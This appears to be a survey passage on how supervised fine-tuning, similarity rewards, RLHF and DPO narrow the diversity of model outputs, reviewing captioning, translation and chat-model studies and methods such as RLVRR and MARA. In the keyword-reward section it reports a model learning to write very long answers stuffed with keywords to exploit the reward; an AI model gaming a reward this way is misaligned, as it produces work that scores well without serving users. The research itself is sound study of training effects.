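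Training several times on the same references also leads to memorising. Jiang and colleagues ran SFT for three passes over their data and compared the result with a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. On the training prompts, the SFT model's answers shared more n-grams with the references than the RL model's did. On new prompts this advantage disappeared and even reversed. They didn't test whether the memorising also reduced variety, but the survey results for Qwen3.5 2B suggest that it can when the dataset is small.

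### Image captions under a CIDEr reward

Image captioning is the clearest test of a similarity reward, because the standard dataset, COCO, has at least five human captions per image. The usual reward is CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). It represents a caption by its n-grams of up to four words, gives rare n-grams more weight, and averages the caption's cosine similarity to each human caption. As with any average over references, the consensus answer scores highest.

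Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, trained two captioning networks on a mixture of log-likelihood and CIDEr, and varied the weight of CIDEr from 0 to 20. They then sampled ten captions for each test image. To measure variety, they computed the CIDEr similarity between every pair of captions and took the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix, much as the Vendi score does. With $\lambda_1$ the largest eigenvalue and $m$ the number of captions, their score is

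$$-\log_m\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}},$$

which is 0 if all the captions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. On 100 images, it had a correlation of 0.62 with crowd workers' ratings of diversity.

As the weight of CIDEr rose, the captions became more similar to the human ones but less varied. At the extremes, ten captions sampled for an image were nearly always all different if the network was trained only on likelihood, and almost always the same if it was tuned on CIDEr. The CIDEr reward also drastically reduced the number of different words the networks used across all images. People used the largest vocabulary, even though the dataset held only half as many human captions as each network wrote.

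Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. The likelihood-trained networks often chose wrong words when sampling, and two of them had higher diversity scores than people. But the CIDEr-trained networks were far less varied than people, so the reward also removed valid variety. Wang and Chan came closest to human captions in both accuracy and variety when they trained on likelihood and CIDEr together, with a weight of 5 on CIDEr.

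If a CIDEr reward only made a network more confident, raising the sampling temperature would undo the damage. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020) tested this in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* by sampling from likelihood-trained and CIDEr-trained networks at many temperatures and with several other sampling methods. They scored each set of five captions by the objects, attributes and relations the captions mentioned. A caption that added a correct detail could raise the score, one that repeated the others left it unchanged, and one that added a mistake lowered it.

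The CIDEr-trained network wrote better single captions, with a CIDEr score of 1.21 compared with 1.11 for the likelihood-trained network. Its captions became more varied at higher temperatures, but as sets they were worse than the likelihood-trained network's in every setting. Luo and Shakhnarovich suspect that the reward concentrates probability on a few words and leaves the rest in no useful order. A higher temperature makes all the unlikely words more common, so it can't separate good alternatives from mistakes that are equally unlikely.

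The likelihood-trained network had the opposite problem, which was easier to fix. In a version without attention, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the ratio of different word pairs to words from 0.81 to 0.55, but raised the accuracy of the most likely of five captions from 0.214 to 0.260 on METEOR, another similarity measure. Luo and Shakhnarovich therefore question whether mixing in CIDEr is necessary. They found the same pattern on a second dataset, Flickr30k.

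### BLEU rewards in translation

Researchers in machine translation turned to reinforcement learning because they wanted to train systems on BLEU, the measure they used to judge them. They also wanted models to practise continuing from their own words, which may contain mistakes, as well as from references. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect of this training on a German–English system. BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73, while the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

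The reward may not have caused the sharpening. In a simulation with a single next-token choice, Choshen and colleagues gave every token a reward of 1. On average, such updates leave the model's parameters unchanged. But each update raises the probability of the token the model just sampled, which was usually already likely, so most updates make the distribution more peaked. One step reduced the average entropy from 2.90 to 2.85.

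Another simulation used an informative reward, giving 2 to one correct token, 1 to the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 to the rest. After 100,000 steps the entropy was about 0.001, so the model had practically settled on one token. Yet the correct token became the most likely one only if it had started in second place. In the real system, when the reference's next token wasn't ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower in about half the cases. This training can therefore remove variety without making the outputs match the reference. It also treats every alternative to the reference's token as inferior, although many would begin an equally good translation.

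Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the suggestion that sharpening, and not the reward, had produced the gains in BLEU. They took a German–English system trained on WMT data and adapted it to transcribed talks in several ways:

| Training on the talks | Rise in the probability of the most likely token | BLEU |
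|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.4 |
| The same reward for every output | 115% | 20.4 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.6 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 95% | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training | 104% | 27.1 |
| SFT on the references | 25% | 29.4 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations of a sentence and shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU. A constant reward sharpened the distribution most but improved nothing, so Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that the content of the reward matters. They also found that sampling at a higher temperature during training reduced the sharpening, but in this experiment it also reduced the gain in BLEU.

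Although they disagreed about why translations improved, both teams found that reinforcement learning made the next-token distribution more peaked. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, SFT on the same sentences raised BLEU more than training with any of the rewards and sharpened the distribution least. SFT had an advantage, however, because it used the references themselves, while the other methods used only scores. Neither team sampled several translations of each sentence to measure how much they varied. A sharper distribution makes repetition more likely, but it doesn't show how many good translations have disappeared.

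The benefit to readers was also uncertain. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, cites an early large system in which reinforcement learning improved BLEU scores but not human evaluations.

### BLEU rewards for language models

Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU as a reward, this time for general requests, where a good answer may share few phrases with any reference. They first used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, to check how often BLEU agrees with people about which of two chatbot answers is better. With five references by different language models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched people's choices 65.1% of the time. Two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6% in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the better one.

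The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one written by a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, choosing those on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. These are the averages over four benchmarks on which a language model graded the answers:

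| Model | Before | SFT | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%.

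The BLEU reward did less well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5 7B trained with it averaged 31.6 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 36.3 after SFT on the same number of examples. Jiang and colleagues drew their training prompts at random, whereas Chang and colleagues had selected hard ones and found that this helped.

To test whether a single reference harms creativity, Chang and colleagues looked at the creative tasks in one benchmark, WildBench. The 7B model scored 66.7 when trained with the BLEU reward, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with SFT. They conclude that the BLEU reward does not compromise creativity, but these scores measure only the quality of one answer per prompt. The model produced that answer by always taking the most likely token, so a model that could write a hundred good lighthouse stories would get the same score as one that could write only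 the best of them.

Another of their observations does point to narrowing, though across prompts. After training with BLEU, the 3B Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 7B model 27.1%. The phrase was rare before training and appeared in under 1% of the references, so closeness to the references can't explain the habit. With the reward model, the two models instead began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO, the training algorithm used with both rewards, amplified slight preferences that the Qwen models already had. Llama didn't develop the habit.

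### Rewarding keywords and style

Jiang and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), compares only selected parts of the reference with the output. For each prompt, a language model lists the key points that an answer has to address. It then picks out the words or short phrases in the reference that express each point, which make up about 15% of the reference's text. During training, a program finds these keywords in the model's output and compares their order with that in the reference. For one key point, the score is

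$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword sequence}},$$

where a common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with others in between.

If the reference has the keywords "snow", "delay" and "one hour", in that order, an output with the same keywords in the same order scores 1, however it phrases the rest. An output with the order "delay", "snow", "one hour" scores 2/3, because only two keywords can be matched in order. One that says "snow" three times before continuing correctly has five keywords and scores 3/5. When Jiang and colleagues instead counted the share of keywords present, the model learned to write very long answers that contained as many as possible, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

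The other half of the reward is a style score. A language model writes three to six short programs that check features of the reference such as length, number of paragraphs and use of headings, and gives each check a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

RLVRR compares content with three references per prompt and takes the highest score for each key point separately. This allows different wordings, but an output can also earn full marks by combining incompatible points from different references, much as BLEU can reward pieces of two translations. For example, an answer about whether to take a job could match one point from a reference that recommends accepting and another from a reference that recommends waiting. The style checks use only one reference, so a good answer with a different length or layout still loses marks.

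On Qwen2.5 3B, RLVRR reached an average of 31.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 28.8 for a reward model and 26.7 for SFT on the same number of examples. With one reference instead of three, it reached 30.7, so the extra references hardly affected quality. This test doesn't show whether they affected variety.

To check variety, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. They measured Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more variety. The score was 24.0 for RLVRR, 23.9 for the model trained with a reward model, and 23.7 for the instruct model, the version of Qwen its developer had tuned to follow instructions. They conclude that RLVRR does not sacrifice diversity.

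The figures show only that RLVRR's wording varied about as much as that of two other tuned models. If tuning had already narrowed those models' outputs, all three could be well below the human level of variety. Self-BLEU also doesn't measure whether the content varied.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Developers can also reward a model for how probable it considers the reference, without comparing the reference with anything the model writes. The method suits models that reason in text before answering, because most datasets contain answers but no reasoning to imitate. The model writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, and the reward depends on how probable the reference $y^*$ then is as the answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions, including

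$$r_{\text{prob}}=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\log}=\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z).$$

Rewarding the logarithm of the reference's probability, rather than the probability itself, makes a large difference to how varied the outputs are. When the model answers without reasoning first, the probability reward is equivalent on average to rewarding only exact matches, so the optimal model always gives the most common answer, whereas the logarithmic reward is equivalent to the SFT objective. Another version, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues adapted from RLPR, averages the probabilities of the reference's individual tokens. For answers of equal length, this average is highest when the model is certain of the most common next token at every step, so it also favours narrow outputs.

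The logarithmic version of the reward discourages a model from planning its answer whenever the reference might go another way. Suppose half of people write a story in which the keeper is rescued and half write one in which he drowns. One model chooses an ending while reasoning, picking each half the time, and then gives that ending a probability of 99%. Another leaves the ending open and gives each a probability of 50% when it starts writing. Readers would get the same mix of endings from both, but the expected reward is $0.5\log0.99+0.5\log0.01=-2.31$ for the model that plans and $\log0.5=-0.69$ for the one that doesn't. A variant called JEPO averages the probability over several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm. With four pieces of reasoning, the planning model's expected reward improves to $-0.96$.

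Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the rewards on mathematics problems with short answers, and on proofs and general requests with long ones. On short answers, all the versions produced about the same share of correct answers. On long answers, the model learned almost nothing from the plain probability reward, because the chance of reproducing a long reference exactly is practically zero. The logarithmic reward performed about as well as SFT, but the model's reasoning shrank to very little, possibly because of the penalty on planning, and from then on the training was largely SFT. The researchers measured correctness and the probability of the references but not how much repeated answers varied, so the predicted difference in variety between the two rewards remains untested.

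### Which kinds of closeness narrowed the outputs

The evidence on variety is uneven, and the comparisons differ from one kind of training to another:

| Training signal | Effect on variety | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of people's answers (SFT) | Moved towards the human level; small datasets sometimes narrowed it | People |
| CIDEr, captions | Fell until captions repeated | People and likelihood-trained networks |
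| BLEU, translation | Next-token choices became more peaked | The model before training |
| BLEU, language models | More answers with the same opening words | The model before training |
| Keywords and style checks | About the same variety of wording | Other tuned models |
| Probability of the reference, after reasoning | Not measured | |

Training models to match the whole reference text caused the clearest narrowing, in captions. Training them to maximize the likelihood of the references did not narrow outputs when there were many examples and they came from the people whose variety the model was meant to reproduce. Matching only keywords leaves more freedom in phrasing, but nobody has shown that it preserves variety in plots or advice. To test that, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same references, one with each method, then sample each copy repeatedly on prompts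 that many people have answered and compare the outputs with the human answers. None of these studies did this for stories, advice or contested questions.

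## How much variety does preference tuning remove, and why?

Developers of chat models usually follow SFT with preference tuning, which rewards answers that raters like rather than answers close to a reference. In one of the first careful tests of how this affects variety, Kirk and colleagues compared an SFT model for summarising Reddit posts with the model that RLHF made from it. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries higher, but summaries of the same post varied much less, both in their n-grams and in embedding distance. Diversity measured by natural language inference (NLI) hardly differed. Variety across summaries of different posts fell much less.

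They also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, drawing 16 summaries per prompt from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Across prompts, these summaries were about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so, when measured by n-grams and embedding distance. The raters' taste, as captured by the reward model, therefore can't fully explain the loss of variety across prompts, and the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

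When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both the quality and the variety of answers to the same prompt fell. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety by keeping the model closer to the SFT model. But that prediction comes from the formula for the optimum, which real training runs may not reach.

In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between the RLHF and SFT models. They suspected their measures were at fault, because these suit outputs of about a sentence, and RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores. Another possible reason is that an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the SFT examples for this task, so the SFT model may already have been narrow. The study compared RLHF only with SFT, so it didn't measure how much diversity SFT had removed. *Exploring Data Scaling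 Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports a loss of diversity during RLHF, as the entropy of the model's responses fell continuously.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model after every stage of training, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to measure each stage separately. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, they sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and computed the embedding distance between them. The versions belong to three lines:

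- Think reasons in text before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.
- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
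- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

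DPO, the only stage that used preference pairs, accounted for 23 of the 66 points lost in the Instruct line but only 4 points in the Think line.

The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because SFT in that line started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%, DPO reduced it to 39%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 34%. The 38-point loss in the table is therefore the net result of a 62-point loss and a 24-point recovery. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, but add that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

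The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the shares of the base model's diversity at successive points on the way to the final Instruct model, calculated from the paper's detailed results:

| Task | After Think SFT | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 20% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 93% | 45% | 33% |
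| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | 25% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| User requests (WildBench) | 48% | 39% | 36% | 35% |

DPO removed a lot of variety from news summaries, just after the second round of SFT had restored it. Variety matters most for stories and questions about values. Stories had lost about half of their variety, and answers about values at least 65%, before the developers used any preference pairs. DPO then removed another 9 to 11 points from the Instruct line and 3 to 6 from the Think line.

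The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they also improved much less than the Think and Instruct models, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, whereas it preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories 97% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The kind of reward may also have mattered. One model trained on whether code passed its tests kept 88% of the base model's diversity, while one trained on whether answers followed instructions kept 99%. But a second code-trained model, which trained for longer, kept clearly more than the first, so the reward alone can't explain the gap.

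### More varied wording, less varied content

On story prompts, wording became more varied between the base model and the final Think model, but content became less varied. The n-gram score (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, which means that 16 stories had about as much variety as two or three unrelated ones. The Instruct line ended at almost the same values.

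Some of the rise in EAD may come from the sampling settings. EAD also falls when a text repeats its own phrases, which base models often do at low temperatures. But even at its recommended temperature of 1, the base model scored 0.36, far below the tuned models.

On PRISM, whose prompts deal with values and contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance, but its NLI diversity fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. A score above 1 indicates conflicting claims, so the Think model's answers still contradicted one another. Both results are possible if, for example, most answers raise the same considerations but some reach different conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the conflicts reflected different positions or inconsistency. The Instruct model's NLI diversity fell to 0.95, which suggests that its positions converged as well. Neither measure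 shows which opinions disappeared.

The researchers also tested whether the Think models' outputs were narrower because the models reason before answering, by making them answer immediately. They concluded that this recovered no diversity and that the narrowing is in the weights. Their detailed results support this for mathematics and PRISM, where embedding distance barely changed, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries' win rate against the reference summaries also fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the recovered variety may have been bad summaries.

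### How much of the loss is the removal of errors

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the fall in embedding distance persists among correct outputs:

$$\text{share that persists}=\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{all}}^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

If preference tuning reduced variety only by removing errors, none of the drop in variety would remain among correct outputs. On IFEval, whose prompts set checkable conditions such as a required format, 83.4% of the drop remained. The share was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for the short programming tasks in MBPP, and less than 10% for those in HumanEval. Most of the base model's variety on HumanEval came from failed programs. The distance between its programs was 0.411 overall but only 0.123 among the correct ones.

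The published figure of 38% for MBPP conflicts with the paper's table. From the base model to the final Think model, the distance fell from 0.291 to 0.089 across all programs, a drop of 0.202, and from 0.196 to 0.064 across correct programs, a drop of 0.132. The second drop is 65% of the first. The same calculation for the final Instruct model gives 62%. The published 38% may be the share of the loss that came from removing errors. If so, most of the narrowing on MBPP was a loss of variety among correct programs.

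No such check exists for stories or answers about values. Since the base model's stories lost 97% of comparisons with the tuned models' stories, some of its extra variety probably came from stories that few readers would want. The 63% loss for stories therefore probably overstates how many good stories disappeared, by an unknown amount.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reached the opposite conclusion by counting variety only above a quality threshold. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise it, preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories about the lighthouse keeper, each with a different plot, but only three are good. A tuned model also writes 16, of which 15 are good, and those 15 are split equally among five plots. The tuned model has then produced more distinct good plots, five rather than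 three. But the base model's good stories all have different plots, while two of the tuned model's good stories picked at random have a one in seven chance of sharing a plot.

Which comparison matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks for 16 stories and keeps the best ones is better off with the tuned model in this example. If thousands of people each ask once and publish a good result, readers will see the same plots more often with the tuned model. In mathematics, the tuned model doesn't always do better even for someone who keeps the best of 16 outputs. On GSM8K, about half of the base model's 16 attempts were correct, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The final Think and Instruct models produced more correct answers, but these scored 1.3 to 1.6.

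### Similar answers from different models

Asking another model for a second opinion helps only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users, sampling 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models and reporting 25 of the models in detail. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average embedding similarity among the model's own answers exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

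For comparison, answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Answers to the same request would tend to be more similar than this even if each were original. Two descriptions of the same phone case, for example, share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. In the original study's data, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling method. The models' answers resemble one another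 more than answers with different ideas would, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

They also collected new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original finding. Of the 750 answers about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. Some answers listed several metaphors, but of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, so two of these drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time.

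Jiang and colleagues described the answers about time as forming two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In new answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with weavers appearing in only 13.6%. The narrowing is therefore less severe than if only two metaphors appeared. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many answers in a human sample might also use that metaphor. Without such a sample, nobody can calculate the collision ratio or say whether the models are too narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

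*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how often names repeat in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn from the same model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the model chose equally among about 14 names. The names varied by model and language, with Elara and Elias among the most common. This figure describes variety in names across prompts, and a model could repeat names while still varying its plots.

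These studies measure finished models, so they show how similar the answers are but not how much of that similarity comes from preference tuning. Different models also learn from overlapping collections of text, which could make their answers similar too.

### Raters prefer typical text

One possible cause is a bias in the raters' judgements. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Skobelev and colleagues, found that raters tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when two answers are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have the same bias, so collecting more judgements of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

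A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the reward is the true quality $u(y)$ plus a bonus for typical text, $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$, where the starting model's probability $\pi_0(y)$ measures how typical an answer is. Substituting this into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(u(y)/\beta\big).$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and training simply raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. Take the three stories about the lighthouse keeper, with starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20%:

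| $\alpha/\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

A model in the last row would write A almost every time, although raters had found no difference in quality. The effect depends on the size of the bias relative to the KL penalty, so when the penalty is weak, a bias too slight to notice in any single comparison can still lead the model to give one answer most of the time.

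Typicality bias favours the answers the starting model already gives most often, whereas a similarity reward can favour a rare answer such as B because it lies between the others.

### Many raters, one score

Raters also disagree with one another, and a single reward has to combine their judgements. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

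If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward difference that fits this is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. At $\beta=1$, the optimum gives A 60% of the time, the same as its share of the votes. At $\beta=0.1$, A is 58 times as likely as B and appears 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who preferred B would almost never get it. Karouzos and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who likewise found that RLHF with one reward can amplify a majority's preference until it dominates almost completely.

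With three or more answers, the favourite may not even be the one that most people like best. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) showed that merging raters with different criteria amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose the raters of the three stories fall into these groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
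|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 20% | C | B | A |

A wins half of its comparisons with B and half with C, averaging 50%. B wins 50% against A and 80% against C, averaging 65%. C averages 35%. B therefore earns the highest reward, although half of the raters rank A first and only 30% rank B first. A model trained hard on this reward would mostly write B, the story in which the keeper survives but loses his sight.

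Disagreement of this kind is common in open-ended tasks. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements, with 25 people rating each item, and found many pairs of answers that divided the raters. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well on answers that were similar in overall quality but divided the raters. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so their study doesn't show how much variety such training would remove.

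### Few teachers and rejected answers

SFT moves a model towards the distribution that produced its examples, even if that distribution is narrow. Two models wrote all the examples for Olmo's Think line, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why SFT removed so much variety there. A single source can also introduce a recognisable recurring pattern. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, stories involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

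The comparison between Think and Instruct supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others. The Instruct data came from more sources, but it also lacked reasoning traces, included examples of calling software functions, and was used to train a model that had already been through SFT. On WildBench, the model's outputs were less varied after training on the broader Instruct data than after training on the Think data. A clean test would change only the number of teachers and keep the prompts and starting model the same.

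DPO adds a problem of its own, because each training example labels one answer as chosen, $y^+$, and another as rejected, $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both start at 10%. Raising the chosen answer to 20% and lowering the rejected one to 2% gives the same loss as lowering them to 5% and 0.5%. The second case moves 14.5 percentage points of probability to answers outside the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025) for such shifts towards unintended outputs, and Ma and colleagues (2025) for an imbalance in DPO's updates that suppresses rejected answers.

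A rejected answer may be acceptable and have lost only because one rater slightly preferred the other. If the data contain a single judgement of the pair, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, so the loss doesn't limit how far training lowers that probability. Developers reduce this effect by ending training early. The network's generalisation across similar prompts also helps, since an answer that loses in one pair may resemble the winner in another.

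Karouzos and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the Instruct line lost 23 points after DPO but the Think line lost only 4. They argue that the Think model had already collapsed, so its chosen and rejected answers were alike and the updates were small. They did not measure the updates, and the two lines also used different preference data. DPO didn't always reduce variety. On GSM8K, it raised the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.078.

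### How far the evidence separates the causes

Studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, the reverse of what happened in Olmo's Think line. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. The studies may therefore disagree partly because they measure variety differently, and may also disagree partly because their training data differ.

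Olmo's Think line lost 62 points before its developers used any preference pairs, so neither DPO nor the merging of raters in Olmo's own training can have caused that loss. Both may still have contributed indirectly, because the teachers were tuned models themselves, and any narrowness they had acquired would have passed to Olmo through their examples. Measuring the variety of the teachers' own answers would show how much of the loss came from them.

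Typicality bias is just as hard to isolate. Zhang and colleagues found it in human judgements, but GPT judged some of the preference pairs in the Instruct line. A model acting as judge might favour familiar text as much as people do, or more. Kirk and colleagues used human judgements, and their best-of-16 test separates the effect of the reward model from that of the reinforcement learning, but only for variety across prompts.

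The Think and Instruct lines ended only four points apart, despite their different SFT data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model loses variety but not how much remains at the end, and that keeping more will require changes to the training objective. Two lines are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, especially since one started from the other. The conclusion does fit the calculations above, in which a reward with a weak KL penalty narrows the outputs even when the starting model has exactly the right variety.

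## Which changes to the loss or reward keep several good answers?

In theory, a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the proportions they had in the starting model, but during training the most common answer tends to become even more common. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the reward, the penalty or the SFT loss. Many methods push the good answers towards equal shares, which makes a model too varied when people give one answer much more often than another.

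### Extra reward for unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues calculated how much extra reward an unlikely answer needs to become as probable as a likely one. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), counts an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold $\tau$. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one that the starting model finds most probable as the anchor, $z$. It then changes the rewards to

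$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases}r(y) & r(y)<\tau\\ r(z)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big) & r(y)\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

Suppose A and B are equally good and both earn a reward of 1, and the starting model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The ordinary optimum keeps these shares. Under MARA, A is the anchor and its reward stays at 1. With $\beta=0.1$, B's reward rises to $1+0.1\,(\log0.9-\log0.1)=1.22$. The unnormalised probabilities at the optimum are then

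$$\text{A: }\;0.9\,e^{1/0.1}=0.9\,e^{10},\qquad \text{B: }\;0.1\,e^{1.22/0.1}=0.1\times9\times e^{10}=0.9\,e^{10},$$

so each answer appears half the time. With $\beta=0.001$, the extra reward is only 0.0022, but the shares are still equal.

The method works because the bonus cancels part of the KL penalty. For a good answer $y$, the new reward minus the penalty is $r(z)+\beta\log\pi_0(z)-\beta\log\pi(y)$, which no longer contains $\pi_0(y)$. Training therefore stops pulling the model towards the starting model's preferences among good answers and rewards only spreading probability evenly across them.

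If people give A 90% of the time, an even split is too varied, with a collision ratio of $0.5/0.82=0.61$. MARA also equalises the probabilities of whole texts rather than those of their contents. If one ending of a story has 35 acceptable wordings and another has seven, equal shares for all 42 texts give the first ending 83% of the outputs.

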